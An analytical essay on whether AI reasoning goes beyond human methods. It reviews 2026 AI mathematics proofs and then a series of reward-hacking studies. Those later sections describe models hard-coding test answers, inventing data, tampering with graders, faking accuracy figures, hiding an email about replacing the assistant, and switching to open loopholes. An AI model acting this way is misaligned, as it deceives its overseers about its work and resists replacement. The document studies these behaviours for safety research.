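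Silver and his colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when its search took its initial move probabilities from the network trained on human games than from the network improved by self-play, even though the second network was the stronger player on its own. They suggested that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one. Researchers later found similar narrowing in language models.

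*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered standard sequences of corner moves that people had worked out over centuries, then played some previously unknown variations more often. It was slow to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners pick up almost at once.

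| Version | Started from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (early 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

Zero's 89–11 win over Master is weaker evidence that human knowledge holds a system back than it is often taken to be. Like Lee, Master started from human games, yet it won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, and its rating gain over Lee was more than three times Zero's gain over Master. Master also used some hand-designed inputs that Zero did without, so the human games may not explain all of the remaining gap. Imitation alone clearly did limit a program. When the team trained a network of Zero's design only to predict human moves, Zero overtook it within a day.

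Go suits this kind of training unusually well because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and the final position determines who won. Self-play also avoids the discovery problem. Even when both players move at random, one of them wins, so there is something to reinforce from the first game. The opponent improves along with the program, so the program keeps getting a mixture of wins and losses. A language model that started by writing random text would never prove a theorem and would learn nothing from its failures.

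### Silver and Sutton's argument

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but cannot take it much beyond people, because human data by definition lacks new theorems and technologies. They conclude that systems will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

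Silver and Sutton also think that models trained on human data inherit human mistakes. A model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. To get beyond those explanations, either model would have to make predictions, test them and revise its reasoning. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect systems that learn from experience to find better ones.

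They therefore accept much of the premise that models copy human reasoning, but disagree with its defenders about how long the copying will last. Their example from mathematics is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. Like AlphaGo Master, AlphaProof kept its human starting point but moved far from it.

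In 2026, language models pretrained largely on human text proved theorems that nobody had been able to prove, so human data evidently does not prevent new results. But a new theorem can have a familiar proof. Whether a proof goes beyond familiar methods depends on which of its ideas mathematicians already had.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A well-chosen square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

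Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains the construction. Erdős's grid relies on numbers that are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so if neighbouring grid points are 1/√65 apart, each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance one. The model kept the idea of a grid but replaced the whole numbers with algebraic integers, a broader class of numbers with richer patterns of this kind. It built the grid in many dimensions and projected it onto the plane. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the number of pairs at distance one grows at least as fast as n^1.014, which is faster than the conjecture allows.

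The grid came from Erdős and the other tools came from algebraic number theory, a distant field, so Understanding AI concludes that the model applied existing ideas cleverly but did not invent a new technique. When the Fields medallist Tim Gowers had heard only that an AI had settled the problem, he assumed it had proved the conjecture. Mathematicians expected a proof to require major new ideas, and he was relieved to learn that the AI had found a counterexample.

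Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly considered a similar approach but gave it up because such work takes a long time and often fails. The method was therefore unfamiliar in that nobody had carried it out, much like Lovász's use of topology in 1978, but an expert could still think of it. The model's advantage was that it could draw on both fields and did the tedious work.

The model solved the problem about half the time with its largest token budget, so the method was well within its effective support. After the announcement, Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. GPT-5.5 could evidently do the mathematics and mostly needed help choosing an approach.

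People could also use the idea. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes another counterexample, this one to a different conjecture, which Sawin and others built almost entirely by themselves after studying the model's argument.

### The August results and their debts

In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a solution to the Jacobian conjecture found with Claude Fable 5, and others had verified it by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). On 1 August, OpenAI released solutions to, or advances on, ten problems, which it said had cost about $2,000 in tokens. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

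OpenAI said in its announcement that no one had made progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that specialists soon disputed this for two of the most exciting results. One of the two improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognised its central argument from a paper he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and accused OpenAI of plagiarism.

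The other result was a group that cannot be approximated by simpler groups in a particular way, which settled a long-standing question. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first. He then read the paper as he would a human's and found that the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI corrected its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

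The dispute over credit is also evidence about where the methods came from. The model may have remembered the papers from its training text or worked out the same arguments itself. Either way, it reached its result through ideas that human specialists had recently had. Thom warned against concluding from this that the result was routine, because human specialists had the same two papers and had not combined them.

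De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe a similar heated dispute that began in September over how much of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations was due to earlier human work.

### 372 problems in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Gowers's relief in May rested on the thought that machines find counterexamples more easily than they prove general statements. But only 21% of the October results are counterexamples, and most are of the harder kind.

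The most celebrated result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Under the full hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip around that line. The model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8.

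Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof took no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose own techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". According to Leech and colleagues, the paper with the proof establishes a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers survive a set of exclusions, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The judgement that the proof drew on known ideas deserves more weight than most, because number theorists had worked through the proof.

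Other results in the release departed further from what people had been doing. Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has whole-number solutions, and one result extends it to fractions. That version had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a simple enough formula. The model's proof does not need such a definition. Another result is a method for multiplying n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, where the previous record was about n^2.37. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says the new method takes a completely different approach from the old one.

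In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick, one he had often used himself, in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. The solutions also drew on two recent papers that built on the trick. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. The trick was familiar to a handful of people in one area of mathematics, but not as a method for either of these problems.

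These are first impressions of a few results out of hundreds, and people are more likely to write about a surprising proof than a dull one. The day after the release, it seemed to Aaronson that humans had so far understood almost none of the proofs.

### A new code for Unique Games

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks the least like human work of any in the same release. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the best standard approximation is NP-hard, and so almost certainly impractical.

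Proofs of this kind usually use a code to turn one problem into another. The code represents each possible answer as a long string, and a test reads a few positions to check that the string is close to a valid one. The hard part is finding a code and a test that work well together. Researchers had mostly used a few well-studied codes, including the long code and the short code.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the paper the night it came out. In messages that Aaronson, her husband, published, she said the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" with a crazy recursive construction, and called it "alien craziness". She found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results.

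This is the best example of an unfamiliar idea among the year's results, though not a complete break with human practice. Any specialist would have tried the overall plan, a code with a test, but the main component is strange. Moshkovitz also suspects that another proof may exist using a more natural code. If she is right, the model took a strange route when a more human one was available, which we would not expect if the premise about copying were true. But she was reporting a first reading, and some of what seemed alien may have been bad writing. Human researchers were also making progress. Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own before the AI proof appeared, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

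### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Terence Tao had earlier said such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected.

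*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate limits how far a certain weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would eventually push the count past that limit, so there are none there, and a known symmetry then rules out nontrivial zeros to the left.

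The hard estimate relies on established tools: theta lifts (which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another), Galois representations, and bounds of a type that goes back to Kenkichi Iwasawa. The proof uses them in a less ordinary way. To study primes up to x, it links about √x theta lifts in a chain, so the chain gets longer as x grows. Alpöge traces the central idea to an argument Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the problem, and says that Claude suggested the length of the chain.

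This looks more like Tao's new connection than a new type of mathematics. Zador tried to measure such connections by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, the equivalent of 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%. The sorting was rougher for two of the other proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Zador is not a mathematician, and he generated the classification automatically from the names of files and results. A proof of 17 million lines would probably touch many fields in any case.

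Specialists cannot yet say much more. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's outline makes no sense to experts in the field, one of whom compared it to the writing of an insane person. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying that for the moment nobody even knows why the theorem is true. The written version runs to about 60,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

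A proof that people cannot follow may still rest on ideas they can understand. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expected mathematicians to need years to distil the proof. Only twelve days after the announcement, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the theorem, drawing on one colleague's simplification and another's exposition. It still takes the essential arithmetic bound from the original, so mathematicians have mostly reworked the parts of the proof that were already conventional.

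*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37. Both were surprising, but AlphaGo chose its move without help. According to Quanta Magazine, the Riemann proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. It is therefore weaker evidence of what a model does on its own than the Unique Games proof is.

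### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December Anthropic released an internal Claude model's answer to another old question: whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, leaving aside trivial cases. A Hilbert space is a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles are defined. The model constructed a counterexample, an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) independently rebuilt the formal proof, which passed three separate proof checkers.

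In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built counterexamples on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces and need not have a notion of angle. Mathematicians had not managed to build one on a Hilbert space. Go Check Yourself describes the new operator as a stack of small shifting blocks, and shift operators are among the most studied objects in the subject. The general strategy and the components were therefore familiar. Specialists have had only days to consider whether the arrangement of the blocks contains a new idea.

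### A training method that two models missed

Mathematics shares several of Go's advantages. The rules are exact, a proof checker gives a definite verdict, and a failed attempt does little harm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI models could invent something without these advantages. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models to invent a way of training language models that would do as well as SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet. Each could use 3,000 hours of graphics processor time.

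GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and at equal running times it achieved only 15%. The improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated how original their methods were.

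The models fell back on what they knew, which looks like good evidence for the argument, but the test also required them to make an idea work. Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably read about SDPO in training, and gave Fable 5 the paper itself. None of them fully matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, working from a partial reconstruction of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, so a model in this test might have had a good new idea and failed to make it work.

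The test also covered only one invention and two models that newer ones have since surpassed. It is mainly useful as a contrast with mathematics. Machine learning experiments are slow and expensive, and random variation can make a useless method look good, so a model can try far fewer ideas and learns less from each. If models go beyond familiar methods mainly where they can make many attempts and check each one exactly, their results in mathematics will make them seem more inventive in other fields than they are.

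### What a finished proof leaves out

A proof contains the approach that worked but not how many others the model tried, which is what the premise about refinement concerns. The published proof would be the same whether the model saw the right connection quickly and spent its time on details or went through hundreds of combinations of fields until one fitted.

OpenAI has released very little information that would distinguish these cases. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the October proofs came with the prompts used and a compressed summary of what the model tried. For the rest, readers cannot tell whether the model looked in a distant field on its own or because a prompt suggested it.

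There are some indirect clues. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens on average, which they think rules out thousands of agents working in parallel. That is still enough tokens for a lot of search. If trying an approach takes 20,000 tokens, the agent could try between 50 and 1,000 of them. An approach with a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming up on each attempt would then have between a 5% and a 63% chance of appearing at least once if the attempts were independent, though attempts within one chain of thought usually are not.

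The number of results doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372, or 9%. A model that tried only one known technique on each problem, with a 9% chance of success, would do equally well. With that many problems, some will happen to be solvable with a tool from an unexpected field, and those are the ones the public sees. In the other 3,600 or so attempts, the model might have kept repeating standard methods, or it might have tried increasingly strange ideas that failed.

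For the same reason, Zador goes beyond the evidence when he compares Claude's approach with that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching huge numbers of moves. His map shows how many fields the finished proof draws on, not how many the model searched. The unit distance result would be a good case for studying the search itself, because the model there succeeded in about half of its attempts at the largest budget. Comparing the full chains of thought would show whether the successful attempts tried more approaches than the failed ones or happened to start on the right one.

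## Whether unintended strategies are unfamiliar ones

An unfamiliar method does no harm in mathematics if the proof is valid. The safety argument depends on the premise that unintended strategies are mostly unfamiliar, so that a model which keeps to familiar methods will avoid them.

Many unintended strategies are familiar, however. People invent missing data and report sales they never made, and a model that learned from their writing starts out with these tricks. Other unintended solutions, like the flooded workshop, have no human precedent. Systems that never learned from human text have produced some real examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) mentions a simulated humanoid that researchers rewarded for walking and that moved in a crazy way. Starting from human text could plausibly protect against solutions like that one, but hardly against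 ordinary cheating.

### Eight ways to game a task

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. One is the data-entry task with the empty file described earlier.

| Setting | What counted as gaming it | Human precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing the link to a rating form more often with a friendly customer than with an angry one | A business that asks only happy customers for reviews |
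| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing | Inventing missing data |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that suggests replacing the email assistant, more often than a similar email about a Slack assistant | An employee who hides news of a possible replacement |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota | Padding the figures at the end of a quarter |
| Programming, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer | Hard-coding test answers |
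| Programming, hard problems | The same | The same |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour | A student who writes what the examiner wants to read |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a bad action that earns a high reward over a good one that does not | Taking a bribe |

All eight have obvious human precedents. The email case is the least exact match, because human employees aren't software facing an upgrade, but people often protect their jobs by keeping information from their employers. The programming cases are not always dishonest, because a programmer might reasonably treat the tests as the definition of the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some ambiguity may remain, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task, so the intended behaviour can't have been very hard to work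 out.

Every frontier model tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. If the premise is that all or nearly all unintended strategies are unfamiliar, this is enough to reject it.

The study is much weaker evidence that strange strategies are rare. The researchers chose the eight exploits in advance, so an exploit nobody had thought of would not have counted. They also favoured exploits easy enough for weaker models to carry out, and they acknowledge that this selection may have caused them to miss more complex behaviour.

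### Before and after reinforcement learning

To see what reinforcement learning contributes, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, in which developers had made the second model by giving the first further training in reasoning:

- DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1
- Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2
- Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B
- Olmo 3 32B before and after its final stages of training

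The second model in every pair gamed its tasks more often than the first. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%, so a rate of 10% would have risen to between 13% and 27%. The Olmo pair had the smallest increase, perhaps because its first model had already picked up habits from the reasoning models it imitated. The next smallest was DeepSeek's, at 56%.

The average rate rose by 301% in the coding settings but by only 43% in the others. One explanation is that all of these models practised on coding problems and may have learned to exploit faulty tests. Another is that the earlier models were sometimes not good enough to cheat. Some of them couldn't submit anything in the data-entry task, which counts as a coding setting. The comparison also doesn't completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since R1 also learned from worked examples and the Olmo model went through preference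 optimisation.

Models already gamed these tasks before reinforcement learning and did so more afterwards, which fits the premise about reweighting well. It also weakens the safety argument, because training that only reweights existing strategies can still make familiar cheating common.

Giving a model more time to think made less difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models, which for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. All six gamed their tasks more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales task, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they thought for longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with reasoning switched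 off as at any other reasoning level.

If these exploits were hard to find, longer reasoning should have helped the models find them. It had only a weak effect, which suggests that the models usually noticed the shortcut quickly and that extra reasoning mainly affected whether they took it. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models use long chains of reasoning more to refine than to search, but limited searching does not make a model safer if it can cheat without searching.

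### Shortcuts in longer jobs

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models longer jobs, such as cleaning data, investigating server logs and speeding up programs. Honest solutions existed, but so did shortcuts of the kind a careless evaluator might leave open. A program sorted the exploits into six categories:

- **Leakage:** taking answers from files that are not part of the task.
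- **Tampering:** changing the code or settings that measure the result.
- **Sequence manipulation:** skipping required steps and faking their output.
- **Proxy gaming:** satisfying a superficial check, for instance on the format of a file.
- **Special-casing:** fitting the visible tests without solving the general problem.
- **Denial of evaluation:** disrupting the grader to avoid a bad score.

People use these strategies too. In one task, o3 had to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It looked around the folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the program that checked submissions, made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of the model. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing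 a valid submission given time constraints", an excuse many people would recognise. Where models' reasoning was visible, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, which typically presented the exploit as ordinary efficiency.

R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning, had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models, at 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model but trained with more emphasis on imitation, had a rate of 0.6%. All of their later training differed, so Thaman does not attribute the gap to reinforcement learning alone. The lowest rates are also only approximate. V3's reported rate in one group of tasks is 0.4%, but a single exploit in the stated ten instances of six steps would come to 1.7%. This imprecision is too small to explain the difference between the two DeepSeek models.

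Less imitation after pretraining was associated with more cheating, but the cheating was still of a familiar kind. R1-Zero's most common exploits were faking intermediate results and tampering with measurements.

Thaman also reports that exploits became more common as "chain length" increased. A chain is a series of two to seven linked tasks, each needing the output of the one before. The rate rose sharply at five tasks. The fifth task is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can no longer confirm that its honest work is correct. The finding is about long jobs with uncertain results, and provides little evidence about the effects of longer reasoning.

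Models also cheated more when honest work was harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, and left the same shortcuts in place. A typical honest solution took 23 actions instead of 12. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not cheated on the standard versions, cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases, though increases that small could be due to chance.

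Thaman's program detected exploits using fixed rules, which Thaman warns may miss new strategies from future models. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no exploits, which is still consistent with exploits in up to about 6% of such runs. A human checker may also overlook a new trick.

### Where the cheating comes from

An experiment with a simpler task suggests that reinforcement learning does little to increase a form of cheating unless the model has already encountered it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turned the Countdown number puzzle into a programming task with two files, one containing the puzzle and the other a test of the solution. The model could edit both files, and training rewarded it for passing the test whether or not it had solved the original puzzle.

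The loophole was open to all eight models the team trained, but only two learned to use it. The other six got better at solving the puzzle. The team then fine-tuned models that had not learned to cheat on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in more than 96% of its final attempts. Llama-3.1-8B still did not learn to cheat.

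The Qwen model may also have learned a particular way of cheating from the examples. It almost always rewrote the test so that any answer would pass, as o4-mini sometimes had. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. The examples may not be the only reason for this difference, because the models themselves differ. Both tricks would be obvious to a person who could edit the test and the puzzle.

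Khalifa and colleagues provide good evidence that the starting distribution matters, as defenders of the argument say. But the examples that made the difference came from another model. If developers train new models on the output of older ones that cheat, the new models can start with a stronger tendency to cheat than human text alone would give them.

Once a model has learned to cheat, closing one loophole may only lead it to use another. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model that had learned three kinds of exploit. Partway through training, the researchers copied it and continued training the copies with two of the three loopholes closed, without telling the model. Each copy came to rely on whichever exploit still earned a reward. When the researchers asked directly about that exploit, the copy's reasoning about it improved 12 to 17 training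 steps before it began using the exploit more. Switching exploits is more flexible than repeating a memorised trick, but each copy switched to one the model already knew.

Models can also find exploits during use, if they have enough tries. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), researchers planted loopholes in text-based games and let each model remember its earlier games. Three of the five models exploited them. These models often played several games, with both wins and losses, before finding the loophole, and then almost always used it again. An agent that remembers earlier attempts can therefore come to regularly use a loophole that a single chain of thought would probably miss.

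### What a cap on probability would guarantee

Models already cheat in familiar ways, so the best remaining case for the argument is that starting from human text keeps strange plans rare. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), makes this idea precise. An ordinary maximiser picks the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer starts with a reference distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top few per cent, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

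If it picks from the top 1%, every action in that group becomes 100 times as likely as in the reference distribution, and every other action becomes impossible. No action can become more than 100 times as likely. In general, if no output becomes more than C times as likely, then adding up all the outputs that count as some behaviour gives

new probability ≤ C × p,

where p is the behaviour's probability in the reference distribution. The same reasoning limits harm. The expected harm from a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% is at most 100 times the expected harm from the reference distribution, even if nobody has worked out which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

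Take C = 900, the size of the increase in Byrnes's example of a task whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 90%.

| Probability in the reference distribution | Highest possible probability afterwards | Expected cases in a million runs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.00009% | about 1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.09% | 900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 90,000 |
| 1 in 100 | No limit | 1,000,000 |

The cap is useful for behaviour that is extremely rare to begin with. Even then, if the behaviour starts at one in a million, the cap allows up to 900 cases in a million runs, which could be far too many if one case is a catastrophe. Once the starting rate p reaches about 0.11%, the cap rules out nothing, and at 1% the formula gives 900%. Inventing missing data or hard-coding test answers could easily be more common than 0.11% in situations that encourage them.

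Quantilizers are not designed to prevent common failures. *when to use quantilization* explicitly assumes that the people who write a reward may forget some possible failures but should have covered the mistakes they often make themselves. RLVR checkers often violate this assumption, since a checker with only a few tests rewards hard-coded answers.

### Why ordinary training has no such cap

If RLVR produced the filtered model described earlier, which keeps the starting model's passing attempts in their old proportions and drops the rest, there would be a limit to how much more likely it could make any attempt. That limit would depend on how hard the task is. If one starting attempt in 900 passes, each passing attempt becomes exactly 900 times as likely. Suppose a strange plan that passes the checker turns up once in a million of the starting model's attempts. If honest solutions turn up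 in 10% of those attempts, the strange plan makes up about one in 100,000 of the filtered model's attempts. If honest solutions are also one in a million, it makes up half, and if no honest solution exists, it makes up all of them.

Ordinary RLVR does not guarantee even this, because without a penalty it need not keep the old proportions. Small changes also multiply. In the earlier example, tripling the chance of each of ten choices made the whole solution about 59,000 times as likely. MIRI notes a related weakness in quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games. A cap on increases in probability protects against a strange plan only if it applies to the whole plan rather than to each step separately.

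A limit on KL divergence is not a substitute, because it restricts the average change and can allow a large change in something rare. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a standard result: if the divergence is at most κ, the rate of any behaviour can change by at most √(κ/2). A divergence of only 0.02 therefore allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. This bound is loose, but even by exact calculation, raising a behaviour from one in a million to 1% takes a divergence of only about 0.08 if everything else stays in proportion. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt on which developers measured the divergence. If those prompts included safety instructions, it guarantees nothing about conversations without them.

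### Close to the model, far from the people

A cap would also have to be set relative to the right distribution. Taylor's reference distribution describes what people would do, but developers have only a model that imitates people. This imitator is uncertain about what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to actions that nobody would take. If people never take a certain action but the imitator takes it once in a million times, a cap of C = 900 relative to the imitator allows it up to 900 times in a million.

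Cohen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning would take advantage of this. In a simulated conversation, an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote a teacher's lines, and the base version of Mixtral, a language model, wrote a student's. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They built the agent so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. They had first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but once the agent found a rewarding strategy it in effect ignored the penalty, and a larger penalty kept the agent from learning anything.

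With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. Silence was unlikely at first, so the agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral itself gave further silence a higher probability, so continuing used very little of the budget. With a budget of 10, the agent managed to stay silent only some of the time.

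Raising an event's probability from 1 in 22,000 to certainty takes a divergence of about 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed closer to the imitator than to the people the imitator had learned from.

The experiment was small, with three runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller one, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The strategy is also far less bizarre than flooding a workshop. But it is unintended and very unusual for a teacher, and it came from a model trained on human text.

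Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result about an ideal imitator, which considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour. In a situation that has never come up before, this imitator must give some probability to any simple way of behaving, including a simple plan for getting nearly the highest possible reward. An agent that stays fairly close to the imitator can wait for a new situation and then follow that plan, even if no human ever would. More training data barely helps, because simple new situations keep arising. Nobody can build this ideal imitator, so the theorem does not predict what today's models will do, but it does mean we cannot assume that imitating people better would prevent such plans.

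Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers every plausible account of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these accounts gives it. When the accounts disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. An agent that stays close to this imitator also stays close to human behavior, provided the true account is among the plausible ones. They don't yet know how to build a practical version.

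### Human failings and score-seeking

Byrnes thinks a model gets human failings from imitation, while he expects reinforcement learning to make it pursue a score single-mindedly. He thinks today's models show some of each and are ruthless only some of the time.

The evidence on cheating supports part of this. Cheating rates rose after reinforcement learning in all four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, and R1-Zero cheated more than any other model in Thaman's tests. The model in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* moved to whichever exploit still earned reward, as a score-seeker would. But a dishonest employee might also move to another loophole when the first one closes, and people are also more tempted to cheat when honest work is hard, so these observations don't separate the two kinds of misbehaviour very well.

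Models' responses to instructions are more informative. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, invalid sales fell almost to zero. An agent that cared only about its score would have no reason to comply, unless it expected someone to check. The same kind of instruction helped much less in the programming settings. This roughly matches the mixture Byrnes describes, with stronger score-seeking in the area where these models did much of their practice. The instructions worked as well as they did partly because the researchers knew which exploit to forbid, and nobody can write such an instruction for a strategy they haven't thought of.

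One of Byrnes's readers objected that knowing how much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning would not tell us how dangerous the model is. With the same share, training might produce either a ruthless agent with a few leftover human habits or an eager, humanlike character with some ruthless instincts that it would reject on reflection.

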